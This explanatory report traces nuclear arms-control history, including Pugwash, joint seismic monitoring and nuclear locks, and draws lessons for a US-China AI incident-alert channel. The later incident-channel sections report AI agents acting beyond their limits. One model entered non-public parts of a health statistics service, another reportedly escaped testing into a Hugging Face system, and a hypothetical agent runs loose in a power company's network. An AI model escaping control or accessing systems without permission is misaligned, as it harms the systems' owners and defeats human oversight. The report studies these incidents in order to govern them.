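The best opportunity to control atomic weapons came before August 1945, when Stalin had not yet started his crash programme to build them. Bohr wanted Roosevelt to tell Stalin about the bomb. Stalin already knew about it from his spies, so he also knew that his allies were hiding it from him. Telling him early would have revealed less than Roosevelt feared, and it would have given him one less reason to think his allies distrusted him.

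That might have made the talks of 1946 less hostile, but it probably would not have changed the result. Stalin decided atomic policy himself, and his diplomats had little freedom. Friendships between physicists could influence him only through the advice he received. Skobel'tsyn's letter suggests that such advice could change what Soviet diplomats said about inspection, but work on the Soviet bomb continued as before.

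Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan. They think it would have taken a radically different situation, such as Stalin's death in 1945, less conflict over Europe and Asia, or equal military strength between the two countries. Years of unofficial contact could not have caused Stalin's death or made the two countries equally strong. Historians also know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones, so any conclusion about what might have persuaded Stalin is tentative.

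### How far the comparison with AI holds

The balance of power is more favourable to an agreement today than in 1946, when the United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons. The United States and China both build frontier models, although American companies are ahead. Each country could therefore stop or reveal something similar at the same time, and neither would have to disarm first. Zaidi and Dafoe list parity among the conditions that might have made a bargain possible in 1946.

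Near parity is also dangerous, because a small secret advance could change who is ahead. A country that can survive a nuclear attack and strike back gains little from more warheads, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no similar point in AI after which further advances bring little benefit.

Groves was confident that a shortage of good uranium would keep the Soviet Union many years from a bomb, but the Soviet test of August 1949 surprised most American intelligence officers. American officials might also repeat his mistake with China's chip industry, though Bessent may well be right that it is many years behind.

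Uranium was easier to control than anything used in AI. The consultants of 1946 knew from physics that nobody could make a bomb without it, and they knew that rich deposits were rare. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent, since few factories can make them. But engineers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with fewer chips. A finished model is also a file that people can copy. An authority that took over every large data centre could prevent the training of more powerful models, but it could not recover copies that people had already downloaded.

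The IDAIS proposal to remove dangerous biological knowledge from the training data of open-weight models resembles the hope of denaturing nuclear fuel. Such filtering would be valuable if it worked, but the lesson of 1946 is to test a method like this before building a treaty around it, since even Baruch warned that the public had overestimated denaturing.

Private ownership would also make AI harder to put under international control than nuclear technology. Governments funded and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, so they could have handed most of it to an international authority. An authority for AI would have to buy private businesses, seize them or supervise them closely. Even in 1946, when there was hardly any nuclear industry to protect, Baruch gave private firms a larger role than the consultants had wanted.

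Inspection is probably harder for AI as well. Investigators can detect a nuclear explosion from a distance, but a dangerous new model may produce no visible sign. A large data centre is hard to hide, but an outsider cannot tell whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. The consultants faced the same problem with plants that could make either fuel or bombs. Researchers are trying to solve it for AI with technical checks on how chips are used. These checks might do some of the work of the 300 inspectors.

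Finally, by 1946 people had seen what an atomic bomb did to a city. Zaidi and Dafoe think that fear of the bomb, so soon after a terrible war, made radical proposals acceptable to people who would normally have dismissed them. The dangers of losing control of AI are more theoretical, and a government that doubts them will see less reason to give anything up.

### A Baruch Plan for AI

Zaidi and Dafoe find some encouragement in the fact that a proposal that would have seemed absurd in 1940 became official American policy six years later, with much help from scientists. But they also found that support could be shallow. Baruch and his team favoured control only on terms that required little sacrifice from the United States, and dropped it when the Soviet government refused. The scientists spent much of 1946 arguing over who should run atomic energy at home, which left them less time to examine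 the international plan. Zaidi and Dafoe advise readers to pay more attention to how people made decisions than to the outcome, because a single case might easily have turned out differently.

Supporters of a similar plan for AI would put the most dangerous development under an international authority, so that no country would have to trust another's laboratories. The consultants' argument against relying on inspection supports such a plan, because it applies to any technology whose peaceful and military uses are hard to separate. The researchers who called in October 2026 for a body to enforce safety standards were proposing something more modest.

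An agreement to control atomic weapons in 1946 would have deprived the United States of its main defence against the Soviet army and required Stalin to let foreigners map Soviet uranium deposits. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, attributes the failure to reach an agreement to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. ControlAI considers this sacrifice largely symbolic and wants to design agreements that make it politically easier, but it underestimates how much both countries would have given up.

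Signore Galilei's essay *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a single monopoly over a dangerous technology may be "far less feasible" than partial, targeted enforcement. Its example of such enforcement is the International Atomic Energy Agency, a much weaker body that governments set up in 1957.

The authority might also be dangerous. Baruch wanted it to know more about atomic energy than any country, because otherwise it could not recognise cheating. An equivalent body for AI might have to build the most powerful systems in the world, and might then lose control of them. Whoever controlled the authority would have an enormous advantage. Skobel'tsyn predicted in 1946 that any such organisation would probably be American. Chinese officials would have the same worry about a body that depended on American companies for its experts and models.

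Supporters of a strong authority can fairly object that partial measures did not stop the nuclear arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union had fewer than 20 nuclear weapons in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

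## What scientists' contacts achieved in later nuclear diplomacy

After the United Nations talks on atomic energy failed, American and Soviet scientists had almost no chance to discuss nuclear weapons with each other until the late 1950s. They then argued for years about missile defence. In 1986 Americans installed instruments near a Soviet nuclear test site. American officials also passed on the idea of a lock that keeps a warhead from going off without permission. In the 1990s American weapons laboratories began working with their Chinese counterparts. Participants have claimed credit for several treaties, and some of these claims are much better supported than others.

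### Pugwash and the limit on missile defences

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test was much larger than expected and showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive fallout, killing one of the crew. The next year Albert Einstein, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and nine others signed a manifesto urging scientists from East and West to meet. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian fishing village of Pugwash. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) reports that the organisers invited people as individuals, kept the discussions private and published a statement of findings. Scientists' dialogues on AI now use much the same method.

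Scientists could not have started the Pugwash meetings under Stalin. Kraft and colleagues consider the political thaw after his death in 1953 the most important condition that made them possible. Even then, the Soviet government decided which scientists could attend and monitored what they said.

By 1962 the conferences had grown to 175 people, too many for detailed discussion. Participants at the 1960 Moscow conference had already proposed a smaller US-Soviet study group, and the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led its American side from 1962 to 1975. The Ford Foundation helped pay for the group. The foundation's president from 1966, McGeorge Bundy, had opposed informal contacts with Soviet scientists as President Kennedy's national security adviser, according to Evangelista (2025), in *University-Government-Foundation Collaboration on Arms Control and Security Policy in the United States*.

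The group's best-known subject was anti-ballistic missiles, which are meant to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Some American scientists had concluded that these defences would make war more likely. If each country had 1,000 missiles and a defence that could stop 300, neither could stop a full attack. But a country that struck first and destroyed 700 of the other's missiles could stop all 300 that remained. Each country would therefore have a reason to strike first in a crisis and, in calmer times, to build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defence.

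In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites. *Unarmed Forces* (1999), by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, makes the strongest case that scientists helped bring the treaty about. Drawing on Russian archives and interviews with participants, Evangelista argues that American scientists persuaded influential Soviet scientists, who in turn persuaded Soviet leaders. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* carefully tests each link in this argument.

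Rani finds strong evidence that the Americans changed some minds. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical of the American argument, but later that year, after more informal meetings, he was sympathetic. Two American scientists who met him before and after credited those meetings with the change. Soviet scientists could have read the argument in American journals, but the writers there were concerned with American interests. In person, people they had come to trust could explain why limits would serve the Soviet Union too.

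There is less evidence that Soviet scientists then changed their leaders' minds. They had access, since several knew members of the top leadership or worked under people who did. In 1967, a disagreement between a scientist and a military official at a conference caught the leaders' attention, and Soviet officials attended a meeting of the study group that December. But almost no records survive of a scientist making the case directly to a leader, perhaps because of Soviet secrecy.

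Premier Alexei Kosygin still argued for missile defence when he met President Lyndon Johnson in June 1967, three years after the head of the delegation had changed his mind about it. If the scientists persuaded the Soviet leadership, they took a long time, and by then American officials were making the same argument against missile defence.

Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. They wanted an arms agreement to improve relations, and they may have decided that their defences would never work. If so, they gave up little by signing and did not need scientists to persuade them. Rani considers this about as likely as Evangelista's account, in which some leaders still hoped the technology would work and the scientists' warnings were decisive.

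The political scientist Emanuel Adler puts more weight on events in the United States. In his account, a group of American experts worked out the theory of arms control, the American government adopted it as the basis for negotiation, and the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union. They could have spread through Pugwash, but official negotiators also carried them. The theory does not fully explain even American policy, because the Nixon administration also sought an advantage over the Soviet Union, according to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018).

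Other scholars' views range from confident to hostile. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, credits Pugwash and Doty's group with helping to bring about a "radical change" in the Soviet leadership's position. Kraft and colleagues say only that Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion and may have influenced policy directly, and they note that many of the relevant records are still classified. According to Evangelista's essay for ISSF, an online forum on international security, the historian Mark Kramer called the goal of a world without nuclear weapons "deeply misguided" and criticised Pugwash for pursuing it. Even if Kramer is right about the goal, the scientists could still have influenced the treaty.

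A Soviet document of September 1972 is good evidence that Soviet participants in Pugwash saw themselves as a channel to their government, but weaker evidence that the government changed course because of them. In a draft report to the Soviet Academy of Sciences, the physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov listed the missile treaty among six agreements that he said had resulted from Pugwash proposals. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) reproduces the list. Millionshchikov was a leading member of Pugwash writing about its achievements, and he credited it with nearly every major arms agreement of the period.

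As far as Rani can tell, the scientists' trust in each other did not spread to their governments. She found no sign that either government used Pugwash to share its plans for missile defence or became more confident that the other would keep its word. The treaty did not require much confidence, because satellites could detect the large radars and launch sites that a national defence would need.

The treaty improved relations and made later negotiations easier, but Rani doubts that it did much to slow the arms race. Evangelista wrote in 2025 that the agreements of the 1970s "codified an ongoing arms race rather than ending it". Still, the contacts cost so little that even a modest chance of influencing a superpower treaty justified the expense. The American branch of Pugwash estimated in 1963 that it needed $50,000 a year and usually managed on about half, according to Karnofsky (2019), in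 *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*.

### From a seismic station to a ratified treaty

Satellites are much less useful for measuring nuclear explosions underground than above ground. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed placing "black boxes", sealed sets of instruments that would record tremors, in each other's countries. British Pugwash (2025) says the meeting influenced the test ban treaty of 1963. If so, the influence was indirect, because the treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where the boxes would have been useful.

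The governments had failed to agree on how many inspections a ban on underground nuclear tests would need. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three a year, believing that American representatives had said this would be enough. Kennedy replied that it was not. The misunderstanding shows that mistaking an informal remark for an offer can harm negotiations.

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the explosive power of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments said they would observe the limit, but the US Senate did not approve the treaty for 16 years. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken it.

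The accusation depended partly on geology. Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from the strength of the waves it sends through the ground. The rock under the Nevada test site absorbs more of the waves' energy than the old, hard rock of eastern Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union carried out most of its underground tests. By commonly used formulas, a 150-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan registers at about magnitude 6.1, but a test in Nevada would have to exceed 400 kilotons to register the same. An analyst who used the Nevada formula for Soviet tests would therefore find large violations that had not happened. American experts knew about the difference but disagreed about how large it was, and they had no instruments near the Soviet site to measure it.

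American scientists with no government mandate obtained that access first, and the two governments then went much further.

1. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly because it doubted that anyone could verify a ban.
2. In March 1986 President Reagan invited Soviet experts to Nevada to examine an American method of measuring explosions at the test site. The Soviet government did not accept.
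3. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. It allowed three American seismic stations near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, with Soviet stations to follow in the United States. Amramina and Pilipenko recount this in a Russian history of the project.
4. On 9 July a team from three American universities set up the first station, according to the scientists' own report, Berger, Brune and colleagues, in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*. That October the partners agreed to link all six planned stations by computer. NRDC described this as the first such network between the two countries.
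5. In September 1987 American and Soviet scientists set off three large chemical explosions near the test site to find out how well the stations detected them. The same month, the two governments agreed to open official talks on nuclear testing.
6. In August and September 1988 the governments carried out the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear test in Nevada, and American scientists then measured a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk.
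7. In June 1990 Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed new rules for checking the 1974 treaty. The Senate approved it that September without a dissenting vote, and it came into force in December.

For the official experiment, scientists buried a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and scientists worked out the explosion's power from how fast the cable shortened. Seismologists could then compare this result with readings from distant stations and correct their formulas. The 1990 rules let each country use both methods on the other's larger tests.

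Reagan had proposed on-site measurement two months before the NRDC signed its agreement, so the American government did not get the idea from the scientists. It also preferred the cable to the seismic instruments that the NRDC used. The scientists' most likely contribution was in the Soviet Union, where secrecy was the main obstacle. Thomas Cochran, a member of the American team, hoped the project would prove it was possible to set up stations to monitor a test ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). The project did prove that Soviet authorities would let foreigners with scientific instruments work near one of their most secret sites.

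Opening a secret site is a costly signal in the assurance game, but the Soviet signal was weaker than it looked. The Soviet Union was not testing in July 1986, so the instruments had no explosions to record. When it resumed testing in February 1987, the authorities required the Americans to switch off their equipment during each test. Only the official experiment let Americans measure a Soviet nuclear explosion at close range.

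Gorbachev might have allowed the joint experiment without the NRDC, since he wanted to end the arms race and accepted inspections in other agreements too, including the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. But the seismic stations came before those agreements and gave him a limited way to try out openness while the American government would not join his moratorium. Amramina and Pilipenko conclude that non-governmental organisations can achieve things that politicians cannot. That is a fair description of 1986, but by 1988 the scientists needed the politicians, because no private group could have arranged to measure a nuclear test.

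The evidence is stronger here than for the missile treaty because outsiders could watch each step. The scientists made monitoring possible earlier than the governments did. But the 1974 treaty might have been ratified even without the scientists, and it only confirmed a limit that both governments already claimed to observe.

### Sharing the idea of a nuclear lock

The United States could share one of its safety devices, the permissive action link, without access to Soviet territory. This device is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. Without the right code, the weapon will not arm, even if a thief or a rebellious officer controls it. In June 1962, Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons stationed with allied forces in Europe.

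American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have similar locks, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could destroy American cities. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the principle in a public speech in December 1962. Americans also explained the idea and the reasons for it to Soviet scientists in private. They kept the engineering details secret because these would have revealed how American warheads worked.

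The Soviet Union later fitted its own locks, but Western researchers know little about when or why it decided to. Soviet leaders already took great care to control their armed forces, and for years they stored warheads separately from missiles. They might well have developed locks without American advice. Whether or not the disclosure had any effect, it was sensible because it had so little downside.

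RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the locks on nuclear weapons as a precedent for working with China on AI safety. It suggests that Americans might again protect themselves by helping a rival avoid accidents. The comparison works best for safeguards that one country can describe without revealing how its most powerful systems work. This is harder to do with many AI safety techniques, such as training on human feedback.

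The United States did not follow its own precedent in the early 1990s, when China asked for help in developing nuclear locks. The Clinton administration refused because it feared the information would reveal too much about American weapon designs. The shared interest in preventing an unauthorised launch was much the same as in 1962, but the general idea of the locks was already public, and China was asking for more than that.

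### American and Chinese weapons scientists

Scientists from the two countries had begun meeting before that request. In 1988 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences started regular talks with a group of Chinese scientists who worked on arms control. Several of the Chinese participants came from the institutes that designed China's nuclear weapons. They knew the subject thoroughly and could report to officials, but had little experience with arms negotiations, which the United States and the Soviet Union had been conducting for decades.

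The academy talks also led to a glossary of about 1,000 nuclear terms, matched in English and Chinese, which the two groups published in 2008. Even central concepts can change meaning in translation. The usual Chinese word for deterrence, *weishe*, can also cover using threats to force an opponent to do something, which American strategists treat as a separate idea. The later AI project instead published each team's own definitions.

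In the mid-1990s, the three main American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, started a more practical programme with their Chinese counterparts on ways to verify a test ban and protect nuclear material from theft. In 1998, near Beijing, they jointly demonstrated equipment for guarding and tracking this material. Each country had an interest in the other's success because stolen plutonium could be taken across borders.

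China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in September 1996, two months after its last nuclear test. Signing was a sacrifice because China had carried out about 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000, so a ban left Chinese designers with much less data than American ones. Chinese weapons scientists advised their country's negotiating delegation, and some had learned about verification partly from Americans.

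It is hard to say how much the scientific contacts mattered. Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist who has studied China's behaviour in international institutions, attributes China's decision to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty largely to concern about its reputation. He also argues that taking part in arms-control forums helped create a community of Chinese specialists. The evidence that the contacts gave China more expertise is therefore better than the evidence that they changed its policy. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty.

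The laboratory exchanges ended in 1999. On 25 May a committee of the US House of Representatives, chaired by Christopher Cox, published a report accusing China of stealing design information on seven American warheads. The committee said the thefts gave China knowledge of weapon design "on a par with our own" and described visits and scientific exchanges as opportunities for spying.

The strongest reply came that December from a group at Stanford University. Its members included Johnston; Michael May, a former director of the Livermore laboratory; and Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had advised several presidents. The group argued that the committee had made factual errors and drawn conclusions its evidence did not support.

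Panofsky, who answered the nuclear charges, accepted that spying was serious but said the committee had not shown that stolen information had put China on a par with the United States. China's own scientists had been designing hydrogen bombs since the 1960s, and much relevant information was public. Facts about an American warhead do not amount to a blueprint, and China could no longer test a copy without breaking the commitment it had just made. The committee's staff rejected the criticism and accused the Stanford scholars of making errors themselves.

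The Stanford group was not neutral, since Panofsky had spent years in talks with Chinese scientists and May had run one of the laboratories under suspicion. But an official intelligence assessment in April 1999 supported part of the group's case. It concluded that China had obtained classified information by spying and had probably used it to speed up its weapons programme, but that this had not yet led to any new nuclear deployment. It also found that nobody could determine how much China owed to espionage and how much to open publications, contact with foreign scientists or its own research.

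The timing also weakens the case against the laboratory programme. The most alarming evidence was a Chinese document with details of the W-88, an advanced American warhead. The document was dated 1988, at least six years before the programme began. But less formal visits had started around 1979, and at least one led to a serious leak. Peter Lee, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, later admitted that in 1985 he had told Chinese scientists in Beijing about classified research on simulating nuclear explosions with lasers.

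Investigators did not prove the most famous accusation of the period, that Wen Ho Lee had passed secrets to China. Lee, a Los Alamos scientist born in Taiwan who was not related to Peter Lee, spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. Prosecutors never charged him with passing secrets to China. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling classified information, and the judge apologised for how the government had treated him.

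The laboratory exchanges stopped partly because of the Cox Report and partly because American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, during the Kosovo war, killing three people. The United States called the bombing a mistake, but few people in China believed this, and the Chinese government suspended official talks on arms control. The academy talks survived, as the 2008 glossary shows, perhaps because they involved fewer secrets and did not need a government programme. The governments never restored the laboratory exchanges on the same scale.

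### What came first

The table sets out the order of events in each case.

| Case | Order of events | Political change needed first | Evidence that scientists changed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Missile defences** | Scientists came to trust each other, and their governments later signed a treaty | The thaw after Stalin's death | Disputed, with good evidence only that scientists changed their own views |
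| **Test monitoring** | Scientists worked together, then governments did, and ratification followed | Gorbachev's rise to power | Good for access to the test site, moderate for ratification |
| **Nuclear locks** | The United States shared the idea without waiting for trust | None in Moscow | Weak |
| **US-Chinese exchanges** | Talks led to joint work, which ended in accusations | Better relations between the two countries from the 1970s | Moderate for Chinese expertise, weak for policy |

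Pugwash best supports the view that trust must come first. The Soviet scientists listened because they knew the Americans and believed they were sincere. But this trust was between individuals, and the two governments signed a treaty that they could check for themselves. Pugwash is also famous because it seems to have succeeded. Rani chose it to learn how much an unofficial dialogue can achieve at its best, so it is weak evidence of what a typical one achieves.

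In the seismic project, joint technical work created trust. Neither government needed to believe the other's promises before the first station opened, and each measurement gave both sides better evidence about compliance. Earlier friendships still helped. Yevgeny Velikhov, the vice-president who represented the academy in the 1986 agreement, had attended Pugwash conferences. Gorbachev later told Joseph Rotblat, a founder of Pugwash, that Velikhov was among the scientists who had shaped his views on nuclear weapons.

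Scientists could not bring about the political changes themselves. In his 2023 slides, Evangelista adds that the cost of the arms race and rough equality in nuclear forces made the Soviet Union more willing to cooperate. The Chinese economy has been growing relative to the American one, so cost may put less pressure on Beijing. Americans and Chinese also have far more ordinary contact than Americans and Soviet citizens ever did, which makes any one group of scientists less special. Evangelista leaves open whether Chinese scientists have the kind of access to their leaders that Soviet scientists had.

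## Steps from incident alerts to verified limits on AI

The United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963 and first measured each other's nuclear tests on site in 1988. Many supporters of dialogue on AI want a similar progression, from measures that require little sacrifice from a country to limits that might require a great deal. Critics doubt that the United States and China will have 25 years to do this with AI. Some think the two governments could agree on a limit much sooner if it were narrow and easy to check.

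### The proposed order

Neither government has adopted a plan with the steps below. The order combines proposals from several writers and starts with the measures that require each country to reveal the least. A step requires more trust when a country would lose more if it complied and the other cheated, as in the assurance game.

| Step | What a country reveals | Trust needed | Position in late 2026 |
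|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared terms** | Definitions, most of them already public | Almost none | Two unofficial glossaries, and no official one |
| **Notice of incidents** | That a system failed, and partly how | Little to send a warning, more to believe one | Agreed in September, with no sign that it is working yet |
| **Exchange of testing practice** | Test methods, and perhaps which dangers worry it most | Little, if the methods are general | On the American agenda, but no exchange announced |
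| **Joint or parallel exercises** | How its officials react, or how its models score | Some | Unofficial war games only |
| **Red lines** | What it is willing to give up | Little if nobody wants to cross the line, otherwise a lot | A joint position on nuclear weapons, and a wider military one that China has not confirmed |
| **Verification** | The location and use of its data centres | Enough to let inspectors in | Research only |
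| **Binding limits** | Little more than verification already reveals | The most, unless the other side can detect cheating early | None |

The early steps need little trust, partly because neither country has to bargain for them. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want government experts to meet regularly and compare how they test models for a few dangers, such as cyberattacks and help with making weapons. Each government would take whatever precautions it thought sensible, whether or not the other did the same. They call this approach "parallel", a term they borrow from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment.

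MacCarthy and Schonander see the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as an example of the parallel approach. In their view, the two governments negotiated the timing of the announcement, but each had its own reasons for the policy. Jake Sullivan's account of more than a year of talks with sceptical Chinese officials suggests that agreement was harder to reach than this. The parallel approach also cannot get a country to give up something it wants to keep.

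The two countries could also run the same test on their own models and compare the results, or their officials could work through an imaginary accident together. The British and American AI safety institutes have already tested models jointly, but China was not among the founding members of the international network of such institutes. A joint drill would show whether anyone answers the incident line at night. It would also show each side how long the other takes to make a decision, which would be useful information for an attacker.

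### One warning, from detection to reply

According to EconoTimes, Bessent has said that either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. Lonergan (*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026) considers this alert channel a confidence-building measure, not arms control, partly because it includes no means of verification or enforcement.

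In the earlier example of an American company's AI agent loose in a Chinese power company's network, the Chinese company would probably notice first. The American company could find the cause in its records of the agent's actions, if someone thought to check them. Officials in Washington and Beijing would have to wait for one of the companies to tell them.

Similar incidents have already happened on a smaller scale. OpenAI said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes another OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during testing and entered a system at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

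Somebody in Washington then has to decide whether to warn Beijing. Xiao points to an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, because the people who understand frontier models mostly work for companies and universities, while only governments can handle a national crisis. In the example, the company's engineers would have to convince their managers, who would have to convince a government agency, which would have to convince whoever is allowed to use the line. The company may delay because it fears lawsuits, and officials may delay because they don't want to admit to a rival that an American system is out of control.

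A useful first message would be short and practical. It might contain:

- the time at which the company lost control of the agent, and what the agent is able to do
- the addresses and accounts it is using, so that Chinese engineers can block them
- what the company has done to stop it
- the name of an engineer who can answer questions
- the time of the next message.

The Americans would hesitate to describe the software flaw that let the agent in. Chinese engineers need to know about it to keep the agent out, but American power companies may have the same flaw. The sender could supply the addresses immediately and describe the flaw once American companies had fixed it.

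These details also affect whether Beijing believes the warning. Suppose, using invented percentages, that Chinese officials initially think an accident and an attack are equally likely. If 90% of governments with a real accident would send a warning, and 60% of attackers would send a false one, a bare warning raises the probability of an accident only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. If the message also includes a working way to shut the agent out, which 90% of honest governments but only 5% of attackers would provide, the probability rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.025), or about 95%. The channel's operators should therefore agree in advance on what a warning must contain.

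A channel also makes silence more suspicious. With the same invented figures for a bare warning, the probability of an accident falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 20%, if no warning comes. But Washington might send no warning only because the company has not told anyone about the incident. A poorly staffed line could therefore be worse than none, unless each government understands that the other may learn of an incident late.

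In Beijing, the officials who receive the warning should acknowledge it at once, even before they know whether it is true. Their engineers could then search the power company's records for the listed addresses and report what they find, since the Americans may not know how far the agent has spread. The officials would also have to reach the Chinese military quickly. The channel grew out of trade talks, but military commanders would decide whether to retaliate.

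### Staffing, thresholds and duties

Neither government has said who will staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what either side must do after an alert. Wang Zhiyuan (2026) wrote in *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, two days after the September announcement, that the channel was still a concept. Bessent was leading on the American side, but China had not said clearly who would be responsible for the channel.

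Xiao would start with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies of each country, which could later develop into a fuller crisis system. This is probably the quickest way to get a working line, but the people at the contact points would need authority to act. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' approval alone "produces a channel rather than a process", and that agencies must also be able to evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise action.

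Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the American proposal covered AI incidents that threaten national security. Wang reports that it is unresolved who would judge whether a threat was serious, and whether one country could set the threshold alone. China wants equal treatment. If the country sending the alert decides, it can withhold anything embarrassing, but letting the receiving country decide would allow it to demand an explanation for every failure in its rival's laboratories.

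The threshold also affects how many warnings officials would receive. Wang notes that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had recorded 1,664 incidents of AI acting out of control by August 2026, with 306 in July alone, or about ten a day. Officials who received all of them would soon stop reading carefully. A threshold based on effects would be easier to apply than one based on seriousness. For example, the governments might agree to report any AI system that had altered physical equipment in the other country, as the agent in the power company had.

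The two governments would also have to decide which of them should report an incident. Many Chinese companies publish the weights of their models, so a criminal in a third country could run a Chinese model on rented American computers and attack a Chinese hospital. Bessent spoke of each government warning about its own models, but in this case the Chinese developer would not know about the attack, and the American computer company might know only that a customer had paid for the computers.

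A near miss in the spring of 2026 shows a different gap. Wang recounts a CNN story that American intelligence analysts had used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air to support a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped it. CNN cited four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese spokesperson said they knew nothing about it.

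CNN published the story two days before Bessent and He met in New York, and Wang suggests that it prompted the agreement. The timing fits, but American officials had been exploring an emergency channel since before May, and neither government has linked the two events. The channel as Bessent described it might not have helped, because no system had escaped and the American officers did not know that the chatbot was wrong. They needed to ask Beijing about the ship, so the governments should consider allowing questions on the line as well as warnings.

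### The Cold War hotline and unanswered calls

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The next year their governments set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. It carried text because leaders speaking through interpreters might misunderstand each other or answer too quickly. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators sent test messages every hour.

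In June 1967, during Israel's war with Egypt and its allies, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. American aircraft were flying towards the ship, and Soviet forces nearby might have thought they were joining the war, so President Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin why the aircraft were there. Soviet officers could check his explanation by watching where the aircraft went, much as Chinese engineers could check an AI warning against their own records.

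At first, neither government had to report anything over the hotline. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. The country that owned the weapon also had to do everything it could to make it harmless. An equivalent promise for AI would require the United States to warn China about the stray agent and help stop it.

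Such a promise would be harder to keep for AI than for nuclear weapons, because nuclear accidents were rare and a government knew where its own weapons were. EconoTimes reported that Christopher LaRoche, who drew the Cold War comparison in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and no common understanding of how to respond.

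China has often failed to answer American calls in a crisis. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot and forcing the American crew to make an emergency landing on the island. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials by telephone. The two defence ministries agreed on a dedicated line in 2008, but Kurt Campbell, President Biden's chief adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that it had rung for hours in an empty room.

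In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. The Chinese defence ministry refused, blaming the United States for creating the wrong atmosphere. Beijing often shows displeasure by refusing to talk. In 2001, by contrast, Chinese officials may have been waiting for instructions from their leaders. Some Chinese strategists also worry that a reliable hotline would make American patrols near China safer and therefore more frequent.

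Regular drills and advance permission to answer might reduce delays. Refusals to talk as a protest are harder to prevent, and more telephones would not solve either problem. An AI warning, though, gives Beijing information it needs, while Austin's request mainly offered a conversation. He Lifeng and Bessent also speak often about trade. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency.

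### Which research could rivals share?

Two studies from 2025 offer some guidance on the steps after incident alerts. One examines which kinds of safety research rivals could do together without helping each other build dangerous systems. The other looks for topics where American and Chinese documents already agree.

The first study, by Bucknall and colleagues, is a work of expert judgement, not an experiment. Its 22 contributors considered four kinds of technical work and asked whether cooperation on each could:

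- advance dangerous abilities worldwide
- help a rival catch up
- expose other national secrets
- give a rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They found two of the four kinds of work easier to share, research on verification and writing common protocols. Verification research is unlikely to make anyone's models more capable. An example is a method for proving how much computing power a company used to train a model. Writing a protocol, such as a standard for reporting AI incidents, mostly organizes existing knowledge. That standard would have to supply rules the September channel lacks: what counts as an incident, how serious it must be to report, who tells whom, and how much they reveal.

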